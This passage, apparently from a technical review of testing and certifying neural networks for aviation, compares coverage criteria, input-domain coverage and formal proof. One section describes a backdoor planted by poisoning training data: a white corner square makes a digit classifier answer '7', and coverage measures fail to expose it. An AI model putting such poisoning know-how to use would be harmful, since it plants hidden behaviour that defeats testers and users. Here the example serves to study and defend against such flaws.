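Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, found instead that adversarial examples were spread throughout the cells, even though the criteria divide the space finely, while the available natural images were very sparse. A tester can therefore find an adversarial example without reaching a new cell. Li and colleagues conclude that the errors earlier papers had credited to high coverage more likely came from the search method, which was aimed at adversarial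 examples anyway. This fits Pei and colleagues' small trial, in which the search found more disagreements with its coverage term switched off.

*Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) summarises the argument as a problem of cell size. The cells may be too coarse for adversarial inputs, because a single cell contains both inputs the network gets right and inputs it gets wrong. Such a cell does not meet the third of the five conditions for an informative gap, uniform behaviour within an element. The same cells may be too fine for natural images that the network misclassifies, because such images are rare and most cells contain none. In Li and colleagues' experiments with natural images, a test set's coverage did not correlate with the number of images misclassified.

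Li and colleagues described their work as preliminary. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) disputes the result on natural images, but its evidence concerns combinations of values in the input data, which it counts as coverage of the input layer. This evidence doesn't show whether covering hidden units helps.

### Keeping the number of tests fixed

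Ma and colleagues had shown that adding adversarial examples to a test set raises its coverage, but they didn't try adding the same number of ordinary images. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) reports that comparison for ResNet-20, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. An initial 5,000 images gave 58.5 per cent k-multisection coverage. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised this to 63.8 per cent, and adding 5,000 ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5 per cent.

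The main study used nine pairings of networks and datasets, including two steering networks and a speech recogniser. Each test set had 100, 500 or 1,000 inputs, a random share of them adversarial, and there were 500 sets for every combination of network, set size and attack. If coverage tracks faults, the sets with more adversarial or misclassified inputs should have had higher coverage.

For the five neuron-level criteria tested (neuron, top-k, k-multisection, boundary and strong-activation coverage), the correlation was generally weaker than moderate. Strong-activation coverage had the strongest correlation. When Inozemtseva and Holmes controlled for the number of tests in their study of Java programs, the correlation weakened too.

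*NPC* (2022) is a little more favourable. It proposes neuron path coverage, which groups inputs by the route of influential units behind each decision. This measure rose in most cases as the researchers added more errors to a test set. Neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage responded better to natural errors than to adversarial examples, and sometimes failed to rise when adversarial examples replaced ordinary images. The researchers conjecture that the ordinary images exercised more of the network's main behaviour than their replacements did.

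### Generating tests for higher coverage

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried to raise coverage. They used eight networks, four for handwritten digits, two for CIFAR-10 and two for steering a car. Starting from sets of 100 images, they ran two standard attacks, which search for small changes to an image that make a network fail. They added a term to each attack's objective to reward more even activity across a layer's units, which usually turns on some units that had been off. Varying the settings gave them 2,095 test sets.

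For each set, they measured neuron coverage at four thresholds, along with three other properties. Defect detection was the share of images on which the attack succeeded. Naturalness came from two automatic scores for how realistic images look. Balance of outputs was how evenly the network's answers were spread over the possible classes. The table counts the correlations between coverage and each property, where "strong" means at least 0.7.

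| Property of the test set | Strong and positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2 | 33 | 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 | 44 | 64 |
| Balance of outputs | 3 | 21 | 64 |

Both strong results for defect detection came from the same digit network under the same attack. With the other attack and a threshold of 0.2, the correlation was −0.52 for one digit network and 0.52 for a CIFAR-10 network, so a tester couldn't know in advance whether raising coverage would help. The outputs became less balanced because some classes activate more units than others, and a search for higher coverage pushes images towards those classes.

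The attacks' average success rate fell from 65 per cent without the extra term to 35 per cent at its highest weight. Some of that fall would probably have happened whatever the extra term measured, because a search with two goals does worse at each. The term also didn't always increase coverage. On one steering network, coverage at the highest threshold fell by an average of 16 per cent. The study is therefore good evidence against using neuron coverage as a target for generating tests. Harel-Canada and colleagues present it that way, and don't claim that neuron coverage is useless. Gay and colleagues gave a similar warning about MC/DC.

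Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared two existing methods of generating test images. DeepHunter changes an image's brightness, blur, rotation and so on, and uses coverage to decide which changed images to change further. PGD (projected gradient descent) ignores coverage and changes an image in small steps, using the slope of the network's error to increase that error. They generated 1,000 images with each method for each of eight networks. The networks misclassified between 62 and 94 per cent of DeepHunter's images and between 89 and 100 per cent of PGD's. DeepHunter had the higher misclassification rate on only one network.

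DeepHunter's images were also between 3 and 100 times further from the originals, measured by the largest change to any pixel. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is slightly unfair, because rotating a picture changes many pixels a lot but leaves it recognisable.

### Coverage and robustness

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 networks from four families on digits and CIFAR-10. They attacked each network in three ways and retrained it separately on the adversarial examples from each attack, which made 100 networks in all. They measured robustness with the CLEVER score, an estimate of how far an image must change before the network can misclassify it, and the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how quickly the output can change with the input.

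Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive result was a weak one for strong-activation coverage on CIFAR-10. However, this comparison used the same standard test images for every network on a given task. It shows that networks with higher coverage on those images aren't more robust, but it doesn't compare better tests with worse ones.

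Their retraining results are more relevant, since tests can improve a network only if someone acts on them. Dong and colleagues compared how much each batch of adversarial examples raised coverage with how much more robust the network became after training on it. They found no correlation, except a negative one for top-k coverage on CIFAR-10. They tentatively suggest that retraining may produce a rather different network, whereas fixing a bug in a program removes that bug. If so, the fifth condition for an informative gap, that a remedy is available, fails here too.

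Yan and colleagues got a similar result by adding images to the training data in ten steps of 250 and retraining the network after each. Coverage rose throughout, but none of their 11 measures of the network's resistance to attack improved steadily. Across all eight networks, the correlations between coverage and these measures were mostly low, and all were between -0.4 and 0.4. The 2,500 added images are few compared with the 60,000 in the digit training set, so adding more might have had a larger effect, though Yan and colleagues note that earlier papers had added fewer.

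They also retrained networks, some on examples from coverage-guided tools and others on examples from PGD. Each network became more robust against the method that produced its examples but not against the other. Coverage-guided tests therefore find errors that PGD training leaves in place. But the two approaches also change images in different ways, so this doesn't show that the coverage measure is the reason.

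*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang et al., 2022) repeated this work and added a larger network and a collection of satellite images. Gradient-based methods again found more failures, and examples that raised coverage were no better for retraining than examples that didn't. So far, little evidence supports the claim that coverage correlates with robustness.

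### Several criteria on the same networks

In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) measured both the neuron-level criteria and all four MC/DC variants. They applied the MC/DC variants to groups of units instead of single units to make the measurements practical on large networks. One of their networks, TinyTaxiNet, uses a small image of a runway to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle. The table gives the percentage coverage that each network's standard test set achieved. LeNet-1 and LeNet-5 classify digits, and ResNet20 classifies CIFAR-10 images.

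| Criterion | LeNet-1 | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron, threshold 0 | 100 | 96.1 | 100 | 67.7 |
| Neuron, threshold 0.75 | 23.8 | 67.1 | 14.0 | 52.9 |
| 10-section | 95.0 | 90.7 | 98.8 | 62.4 |
| 1,000-section | 60.2 | 59.1 | 71.2 | 43.5 |
| Boundary | 0.9 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Sign-sign | 5.8 | 10.6 | 24.7 | 27.6 |
| Sign-value | 63.5 | 8.4 | 51.6 | 28.7 |
| Value-sign | 23.1 | 13.7 | 52.2 | 41.7 |
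| Value-value | 100 | 15.2 | 99.6 | 46.9 |

When LeNet-1 and LeNet-5 were run on the same 10,000 images, value-value coverage was 100 per cent for one and 15 per cent for the other. A regulator would find it hard to set a required percentage for a measure that varies this much with the network's design.

About a third of TinyTaxiNet's units never switched on in 7,386 test images. Usman and colleagues take the network's low scores as a sign that its simulated test images may not exercise it well enough. But they also show a report from their tool in which no test covered one unit, and they say that either the tests were inadequate or the network didn't need the unit. TinyTaxiNet's developers would have to guess which explanation applied to their own idle units, or search for images that turn them on.

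### Coverage and diversity

Usman and colleagues also ran the control missing from Sun and colleagues' digit experiment. They made test sets of 800 images each, drawn from one, two, three, five, seven or all ten digits. Of the 14 measures (some were the same criterion with different settings), 11 were highest on the set with all ten digits. The network's accuracy stayed between about 96 and 97.5 per cent on every set, so accuracy alone would not have distinguished the sets.

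This is the best evidence for any of the three claims, but sign-sign coverage, the measure closest to MC/DC, was 0 per cent on all six sets. This is probably because it needs two images between which one unit changes sign while its neighbours don't, and two ordinary images usually differ in many units at once. Sun and colleagues had mostly used a solver to construct suitable pairs. At 0 per cent, every requirement is unmet, so a tester can't use the coverage report to decide where to start.

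*NCCR* (2025) offers a reason why coverage rises with the variety of classes. In three networks that classify digits, images of the same digit produced very similar outputs on the same units, so adding images of a new digit activates new units. The paper concludes that raising coverage blindly is unreasonable, because the units an image activates depend largely on its class.

Coverage also measures diversity only in the features the network has learned. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that high coverage might only mean that the test set shares the training set's biases. For example, if a network for reading airport signs was trained without images of snow, it may have no unit that responds to snow, so a test set without snow would leave no gap in coverage. The missing flaps condition in the wheels-up program left no gap in coverage either.

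### Measuring a whole layer

Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, accepted that existing criteria say little about the quality of a test set, and blamed the practice of treating units one at a time and cutting their outputs into sections. Their replacement, neural coverage or NLC, looks at how the outputs of a whole layer are spread. For a layer of m units,

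NLC = (1/m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|,

where cov(nᵢ, nⱼ) is the covariance of two units, a measure of how their outputs vary together. When i and j are the same unit, this is the variance, which measures how widely that unit's outputs are spread. The score for the network is the sum over its layers. Yuan and colleagues report that NLC correlates significantly with the diversity of test sets for both images and text, and that using it to guide the search for errors turns up better and more varied ones.

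*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026), the newest detailed review of this work, argues that NLC isn't a coverage criterion because adding tests can lower it. For example, if two tests give a unit outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the first two tests are still in the suite. Yuan and colleagues avoided this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. If the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 run first, all four count and the score is 62.5, but if they run last, they are ignored and the score stays at 100.

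Kim and colleagues shuffled standard test sets 20 times and found that the highest and lowest NLC scores differed by up to 10.4 per cent. The last layer contributed more than 89 per cent of the score in every case, so the other layers have little effect on it. NLC also has no upper limit, so testers cannot aim for 100 per cent coverage.

Kim and colleagues also question the evidence on diversity. Yuan and colleagues assumed that 10,000 real images must be more diverse than 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images, and judged each criterion by whether it ranked the two sets that way. But the critics showed that noisy copies of 100 well-chosen images can preserve most of the variety in the network's activity. Two of them, Kim and Yoo, helped to devise a rival measure, surprise adequacy, but their arithmetic is easy to check. The critics accept that the experiment in which NLC guided the search for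 errors was properly designed, and it remains some of the better evidence that a measure of internal activity can help to find wrong answers. The argument over how to validate such measures has since moved on to language models, in work such as *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026).

### Surprise adequacy

Surprise adequacy measures how far a test input is from the training data, judged by the activity it causes inside the network. The tester picks a layer and records its outputs for each training input, which gives a list of numbers called an activation trace. There are two versions. Likelihood-based surprise estimates how common traces like the new one were in training, and gives rarer traces a higher score. Distance-based surprise is a ratio:

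DSA(x) = (distance from x to xₐ) / (distance from xₐ to x_b).

Here xₐ is the nearest training trace in the class the network predicts for x, and x_b is the trace nearest to xₐ in any other class. Suppose each trace records a single unit, class A has training traces at 1 and 2, and class B has one at 5. If a test input has a trace of 3 and the network predicts class A, then xₐ is 2 and x_b is 5. The input's trace is 1 away from xₐ, and xₐ is 3 away from x_b, so its surprise is 1/3. A trace of 4, also predicted as class A, would score 2/3.

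The tester turns surprise into coverage by dividing the range of scores into sections and counting how many the tests reach. Chen and colleagues found that, at fixed test-set sizes, the likelihood-based version had a moderate to very strong positive correlation with faults on more than half of their nine pairings. This is clearly better than the results for the neuron-level criteria. But among Dong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, likelihood-based surprise correlated negatively with the CLEVER score, a measure of robustness.

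Surprise coverage is also awkward to use as a requirement. The tester has to choose which layer to measure and the highest score that counts. The score needs an upper limit because a very surprising input may be irrelevant, such as a picture of an apple given to a network that reads traffic signs. Chen and colleagues found no guidance on these choices for new networks and, on the inventors' advice, set the limits from the highest and lowest scores among their own test inputs. Full coverage would then mean something different for each set of tests. A gap in coverage is also hard to interpret, because knowing that no test scored between 0.60 and 0.61 doesn't tell an engineer what kind of image is missing.

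### Choosing tests and flagging odd inputs

Coverage could also help a team choose which of its existing tests to keep. Usman and colleagues suggest dropping tests that add no coverage, but this can discard useful tests. In their own LeNet-5 data, a tenth of the test set was enough to reach the maximum for neuron coverage and top-k coverage. The other nine-tenths still pushed units into new parts of their ranges, but a team that selected by neuron coverage would have dropped those tests.

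Coverage analysis is more promising as a way to check inputs while the network is running. Rossolini, Biondi and Buttazzo (2021), in *Increasing the Confidence of Deep Neural Networks by Coverage Analysis*, built a monitor that uses four kinds of coverage analysis to detect unsafe inputs. It detected strong adversarial examples and inputs unlike the training data, with little extra time or memory. The monitor only has to detect unusual activity, so it can be useful even if nobody knows what each unit means or how much coverage would be enough.

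### What counts as a fault

Kim and colleagues observe that nearly all research on neuron-level criteria has used adversarial examples as its faults. MC/DC was designed to help find a different kind of fault, logic that the requirements-based tests never exercised, such as the maintenance-mode line in the wheels-up program. An adversarial example usually lies very close to an input that the network gets right, and the same weights produce both answers. The error is more like the mistake in a program that compares the height with 5,000 feet instead of 500, which tests can miss even when they achieve full MC/DC. Neuron coverage's failure to track adversarial examples is therefore only weak evidence about whether it could serve MC/DC's purpose.

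Counting wrong answers is a poor way to count faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) notes that many inputs usually fail for the same reason, so it groups misclassified inputs into clusters that approximate separate causes. Kim and colleagues recommend judging criteria on real mistakes by developers or, until a good collection of those exists, on artificial ones. In a small trial, they made 101 faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 network. The standard test images detected 44 of them, and images that an attack had altered without changing the network's answers detected 46. The difference is too small to rank the two sets, but the trial shows that images can be useful tests even when the original network classifies them correctly.

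Usman and colleagues came closest to testing MC/DC's real purpose in an experiment with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants through the training data. They put a small white square in the corner of 600 of the 60,000 training images, so that the network learned to classify any image with the square as a "7". It was 98.6 per cent accurate on clean images and 10.4 per cent accurate on images with the square. Like the maintenance-mode line, the backdoor is an unintended function that ordinary tests would never trigger.

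They then replaced up to 10 per cent of a clean test set with images containing the square. Five of the 14 measures rose, including boundary and strong-activation coverage. Neuron coverage and the four MC/DC variants stayed about the same or fell. Value-value coverage was already 100 per cent on the clean images, so by that measure nothing was left to test. Sign-sign coverage was 0 per cent with or without the square.

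Even the measures that rose would not have led a tester to the backdoor. The researchers already had images of the trigger, but a tester with only clean images would have to notice the gap in coverage without them. Boundary coverage never exceeded 6 per cent on the standard test sets, so almost every unit would have had such a gap, and the tester could not have told which one mattered.

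## Covering the range of inputs instead of the structure

No measure of the units in Usman and colleagues' digit network would have led a tester to its backdoor. Testers can instead ignore the structure and measure how much of the range of inputs expected in use the tests cover. In *Assured Autonomy*, a set of slides from the US standards institute NIST, Kuhn (2021) calls neuron coverage an indirect measure and proposes measuring the range of inputs itself, then checking that the system handles all of it. One of Kuhn's examples is a car whose camera missed a white truck against a bright sky. Neither white trucks nor bright skies are rare, so it matters whether any test combined them.

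### The operational design domain

To measure how well tests cover a component's inputs, developers must first define the range of conditions in which the component is meant to work, called its operational design domain. The term comes from automated driving, where, according to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), it includes restrictions on surroundings, geography, time of day and traffic. EASA uses it for the learned component alone and has a separate term, operational domain, for the conditions the whole system must handle. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that the component's domain needs finer detail because developers also use it to decide what data to collect.

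For a camera that finds the runway during landing, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives four conditions:

- the runway has distinctive markings, such as a centre line;
- the aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway, where six parameters with stated ranges define the cone;
- nothing hides any part of the runway;
- it is clear daylight, with no fog or other bad weather.

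The second condition could exclude airports with runways side by side, but *LARD 2.0* (2026) extends the domain to airports with several runways. A domain like this also guides developers in making images. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) describes the original dataset, whose developers generated images with Google Earth Studio and a flight simulator and took others from landing videos on YouTube.

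Werner and colleagues wrote a domain for a collision-avoidance network that gives horizontal advisories, as ACAS Xu does. These are some of its 18 rows.

| Attribute | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Type of both aircraft | Airplane |
| Speed of each aircraft | 0 to 600 knots |
| Time until the aircraft lose separation | 0 to 60 seconds |
| Distance to the intruder | 0 to 122,000 feet |
| Turn rate the aircraft can achieve | At least 3 degrees per second |
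| Pilot's reaction time | 0 seconds |
| GPS error | None |

Some of the input ranges follow from others. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 600 knots each cover a combined 122,000 feet or so in 60 seconds, so an intruder further away than that can't reach the other aircraft within that time.

### Completeness and representativeness

A dataset is complete if it contains every relevant combination of conditions in its domain, and representative if it contains them in the proportions specified for the domain. For example, if half of all landings are at night, a dataset with 900 day landings and 100 night landings includes both conditions but in the wrong proportions.

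One way to measure the mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where P(x) is the intended share of condition x and Q(x) its share in the data. It is zero when the two match. For the landings, with natural logarithms, it is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, suggest treating anything from 0.5 upwards as a failure, though this is their own guideline and not a regulatory limit.

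The researchers applied the measure to 1.97 million rows of simulated encounters for a network that gives vertical advisories. They divided the possible difference in altitude between the two aircraft, from −2,800 to 2,800 feet, into 100 sections. The data reached about 90 per cent of the sections, but most of it lay within 500 feet of zero, and its divergence from the intended distribution was 1.04, a failing score. The same data rated "good" on a second measure that is less sensitive to empty sections. The researchers had also assumed the intended distribution, and they concede that real encounters probably cluster near small differences in altitude. The failing score may therefore be due as much to that assumption as to the data.

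Completeness and representativeness also conflict. A perfectly representative dataset contains very few examples of a rare danger, so a network may not learn to handle it, and the tests will seldom check whether it has. Adding more examples of the danger makes the dataset less representative.

### Covering combinations

Suppose a team describes landings by ten factors, such as weather and time of day, with four values each. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, too many to photograph. Pairwise coverage, a form of combinatorial coverage, requires only that the tests include every pair of values for every two factors. There are 45 ways to choose two factors and 16 pairs of values for each, which makes 720 pairs. Each test contains 45 of them, so at least 720/45 = 16 tests are needed. Sixteen would be enough only if no pair occurred twice, which is possible for at most five four-valued factors,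 so ten factors need somewhat more.

The argument for testing combinations of no more than two or three factors comes from ordinary software. Kuhn reports that failures there generally involve one to six factors, but leaves open whether this is also true of autonomous systems.

Some evidence suggests that missing pairs matter for neural networks. Kuhn describes two sets of satellite images, 21,151 from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California, used to train networks to tell whether an image contains an airplane. A network trained on the southern images did worse on the northern ones, but a network trained on the northern images did not do worse on the southern ones. The researchers described each image by 12 features with three values each. About 12 per cent of the pairs in the northern images never occurred in the southern ones, while only 2 per cent of the southern pairs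 were missing from the northern ones. This fits the idea that networks do badly on unfamiliar combinations, but it is a single comparison, and the regions could differ in other ways.

When there are only a few factors, a team can try to cover every combination. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, did this for the vertical advisories. They divided the five inputs into sections, which gave 55,296,000 combinations. Ignoring the previous advisory and assuming that the intruder flies level reduced these to 192,000. Removing encounters they judged could not end in a near-collision left 76,416. With 10 seconds left, for instance, an aircraft that can climb at 3,200 feet per minute can close a gap of only about 530 feet, so they dropped encounters with a gap of 1,000 feet. The simulated data,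 which nobody had designed for coverage, reached 2,001 of the remaining combinations, or 2.6 per cent. The tool lists the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new simulations.

The reductions carry some risk. The previous advisory can change the right answer, as it does in the ACAS Xu rule against ending an alert too soon, but a test with one previous advisory counts for all nine. The researchers also removed encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart. A faulty network could create a conflict by ordering a climb in one of them, and this measure would not require any tests of those encounters.

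### Projection coverage

Cheng and colleagues' k-projection coverage considers every choice of k factors, as pairwise coverage does for k = 2. It extends combinatorial coverage by letting experts rule out impossible combinations, which then don't count as gaps, and give each value a weight. If rain has a weight of 3 and a curved road a weight of 2, the dataset needs at least six images of curved roads in the rain.

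With 20 factors of three values each and all weights equal to 1, there are about 3.5 billion full combinations, but only 1,710 pairs and 30,780 triples. (The paper gives 10,260 triples, apparently a slip.) Finding the smallest set of tests that covers all the pairs or triples is hard in general, so the paper's tool adds one test at a time, using an optimiser to choose the one that covers the most remaining pairs or triples.

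The researchers tried pairwise coverage on a camera system that detects the car ahead. Their six factors were the weather (sunny, cloudy or rainy), whether the road curves, whether it has one lane or two, which lane the car is in, whether there is a vehicle ahead, and whether there is an oncoming one. These give 70 pairs of values, one of which is impossible because a car can't be in the second lane of a one-lane road. Starting from five existing images, the tool needed only six more, from a driving simulator, to cover the other 69. The experiment shows that pairwise coverage can require few new images, but the researchers didn't test whether those images exposed more errors in the detector.

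### Learning the factors from the data

These methods need a list of factors, which is hard to write for something like handwriting. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (Byun and Rayadurgam, 2020) uses a second neural network to find the factors. An image of a digit has 784 pixels, but real digits vary in far fewer ways, so they lie close to a much simpler surface, called a manifold, within the space of all possible images. The second network, a variational autoencoder, learns the manifold by compressing each image into a few numbers and then reconstructing the image from them. One number might come to represent stroke thickness, though nobody chooses what each will mean.

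Byun and Rayadurgam described each image with eight numbers and divided the range of each number into three equally likely sections, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 cells. Manifold combination coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one test image. They compared it with neuron coverage on sets of 28,000 images, where each set contained only one digit. Neuron coverage was between 73.3 and 73.4 per cent for every digit and 73.5 per cent for all ten together. Manifold coverage was between 14 and 30 per cent for single digits and 84 per cent for all ten. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between the digit and the cells its images fell in was 0.83, compared with 0.13 for neuron coverage and 0.42 for boundary coverage.

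This result is not very surprising, since an autoencoder tends to put similar images close together. In *Manifold-based Testing of Machine Learning Systems*, Byun (2022) ran a harder test on nine networks, three each for digits, small colour photographs and steering a car. Byun went through a large pool of images, kept each one that raised coverage, and compared the resulting set with random selections. Manifold coverage was the most effective criterion for finding failures in steering, where the pool came from a different environment from the training data, but distance-based surprise did better for digits and photographs. Manifold coverage also kept the mix of steering angles closer to that of the training data, scoring about 0.8 out of 1 against 0.64 for random selection. But the images it chose were worse for retraining, on average, than those chosen by measures of the network's own activity.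 Ranking images by signals such as the network's uncertainty found far more failures than choosing them by coverage.

Manifold coverage has two practical advantages. It doesn't change when developers retrain the network they are testing, and people can see what a gap represents, because the autoencoder can draw an image from an empty cell. In Byun's example, one empty cell produced a handwritten 0 unlike the zeros already in the test set. Like neuron coverage, though, manifold coverage reflects only features learned from the training data.

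### What the MLEAP project found

The EU funded a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find out for EASA which methods can support claims about data and trained networks. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out and published their findings in EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* in May 2024. They used three test cases: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, with a target word error rate of 10 per cent; spotting dents and lightning damage on aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95 per cent; and reproducing the ACAS Xu tables.

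The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that affect assessments of completeness and representativeness. None of the methods it tried could isolate even some of them, and all of the methods needed expert interpretation. They gave useful information about tables and images, but not about speech. Completeness is hard to measure objectively because doing so requires knowing everything the data should contain, which is usually what the developers are trying to find out.

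The project also examined generalisation, which is how well a network performs on inputs it wasn't trained on. A generalisation bound is a calculated limit on how far performance on new inputs can fall short of measured performance. The bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. They also rest on assumptions about the data. Werner and colleagues note that a claim about generalisation holds only if new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones. A bound therefore can't make up for an unrepresentative dataset.

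Most of the robustness properties that the consortium could verify were local, meaning they held around particular inputs but not across the whole domain. It recommended combining statistical, formal and empirical methods. It also warned that an average such as 95 per cent accuracy doesn't show how the errors are distributed. The 5 per cent of cases that the network gets wrong could, for example, all be lightning strikes near a fuel tank.

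### A hazard that nobody listed

MLEAP's own domain for ACAS Xu shows how input coverage can fail. It has six attributes: the distance to the intruder, two angles, two speeds and the time until the aircraft lose separation. Werner and colleagues point out that it omits the type of aircraft and how fast the aircraft can turn. Suppose an operator installs the system on an aircraft that can turn at only 2 degrees per second, while a strong turn advisory is based on a rate of 3. The developers could have tested every combination of the six attributes and found the right advisory each time. Because turn rate is not one of those attributes, their coverage report would show no gap, even though the aircraft would turn too slowly.

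Werner and colleagues' longer list fixes this problem, but it sets both the pilot's reaction time and GPS error to zero. Every test therefore covers both factors, and neither can show up as a gap in coverage. If a pilot took five seconds to respond, two aircraft closing at 1,200 knots would be about 10,000 feet nearer each other when the turn began. The researchers treat GPS error as negligible because only uncommon events, such as solar storms, make it large, but a safety case for a Level A function has to consider rare events.

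The tabular method deals with omissions by assuming that an unlisted attribute has no effect on the system. The developers must later validate that assumption, but they can only check the attributes they think of.

### Unintended function

Input coverage satisfies the first two conditions for an informative gap much better than neuron coverage does. An oncoming car in the rain is a separate element that tests can miss, and anyone can understand what is missing. The third condition, uniform behaviour within an element, is still a problem. In their study of completeness, Stefani and colleagues count a combination as covered once a single encounter falls inside it, and acknowledge that this doesn't show that the network behaves correctly there. A correct answer on one image of an oncoming car in the rain is weak evidence that the network will be right on the endless other possible images of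 one.

It is hard to rule out unintended function by covering the range of inputs. A tester who described handwritten digits by their class, thickness and slant could test every combination without including an image with a white square in the corner, the trigger for the backdoor in Usman and colleagues' network.

Structural coverage of ordinary code, like input coverage, depends on complete requirements, so it can miss a condition that everyone forgot, such as the flaps condition in the wheels-up warning. But it can reveal code that someone added without a requirement. The maintenance-mode line showed up as a gap in coverage because the tool measured the code itself. Input coverage compares the tests only with a list of conditions, so it can't reveal a function outside that list.

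Recordings from real operations can partly fill this role. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures that de Gelder and colleagues proposed for automated driving. The first is the share of the domain that recorded driving covers, and the second is the share of recorded driving that the listed categories cover. A low score on the second means that vehicles are meeting situations nobody listed. Snow on a runway would probably show up this way once an aircraft had filmed it, but a backdoor's trigger would appear in the recordings only if somebody had already used it.

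## Proof and run-time monitoring as substitutes

Testing can't rule out unintended function in a network, because the network may misbehave on an untested input. A mathematical proof can establish how the network behaves on every input in a region. Aviation rules already accept proof in place of some tests, and a team that uses proof this way can replace structural coverage with other checks.

### What replaces coverage when a team uses proof

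Airbus earned certification credit for proofs about the A380's software while DO-178B was in force. DO-178B mentioned formal methods (mathematically based ways of specifying and verifying software) only as an alternative that the applicant had to justify. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011) says that persuading the authorities was apparently "not a trivial matter". DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, sets out what the applicant has to show when using formal methods.

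*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes the four activities in DO-333 that replace structural coverage analysis. The last column applies them to the wheels-up warning, which should sound when the landing gear is not locked down and the aircraft is either low or has its flaps in the landing position.

| Activity | What the team must show | In the wheels-up warning |
|---|---|---|
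| Cover | A proof of each requirement, with every assumption justified | The proof includes the case TTT, which the four MC/DC tests left out |
| Complete | The requirements specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output | The requirements must also state when the warning stays silent |
| Data flow | No output depends on an input that the design doesn't list for it | The check reveals that the warning depends on Maintenance_Mode |
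| Extraneous code | No code lacks a requirement | A reviewer finds a leftover routine that nothing calls |

Airbus has used proof in this way for parts of the critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M. For each function, an engineer writes down what must be true before and after it runs. A theorem prover then tries to show that the code meets this contract. Because the contracts specify every output under every condition, code that meets them has no unspecified effect when it runs. The proof does not detect unreachable code, so a person finds it by reading the program.

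Most of the protection against unintended function therefore comes from having a complete set of requirements. If the only requirement were that the warning must sound when the aircraft is low with its gear up, a program that also sounded it at random in cruise could still be proved correct.

### Applying the four activities to a network

The inference code can meet all four conditions, like any other program. The weights are much harder.

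A team can prove that a neural network meets a requirement only if the requirement can be written as a formula. This is possible for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, whose inputs are distances, angles and speeds, but nobody has a formula that defines, in terms of pixels, when an image contains a runway.

The main obstacle to proof is the lack of a complete specification. Claviere (2020), in *Safety of NN Controlled Systems*, calls training examples a "pointwise, non-comprehensive specification" and argues that engineers can't refine a system's requirements down to the level of the network. The ACAS Xu table is closer to a complete specification, but Julian and colleagues' large network sometimes differed from it, so an attempt to prove that the two match would fail. A team would need a looser specification that separates harmless differences from dangerous ones.

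The data flow check is easy to pass and reveals almost nothing, because in a fully connected network every input can affect every output by design. In the digit network with the backdoor, the corner pixels that held the white square were as legitimate an input as any others. The check for extraneous code fails outright, because a reviewer can't trace the weights to requirements.

According to Joyce, the committee that drafted the supplement concluded that a component's coverage could practically be established by proof or by testing, but not by a combination of the two. If a team uses any tests to show that the executable code meets its requirements, it must measure structural coverage in the conventional way. A network such as the runway sign classifier has an accuracy target that only tests can check, so its team would have to go back to structural coverage, which a single image can probably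 satisfy.

### How a tool proves a property

A property of a network consists of an input region and a constraint on the output. A verifier looks for a counterexample, which is an input in the region whose output breaks the constraint. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

Changing the last weight in the toy network of Katz and colleagues from −1 to 1 makes the network output the absolute value of its input. An example property is that the output never exceeds 1.5 for inputs between −1 and 1.

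1. Bound: each hidden unit outputs something between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. This is too loose to prove the property.
2. Split: either the first unit is on or it is off. If it is on, the input is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs 0, and the output is at most 1. If it is off, the input is between −1 and 0, and the output is again at most 1.
3. Both cases meet the constraint, so the property holds for every input in the region.

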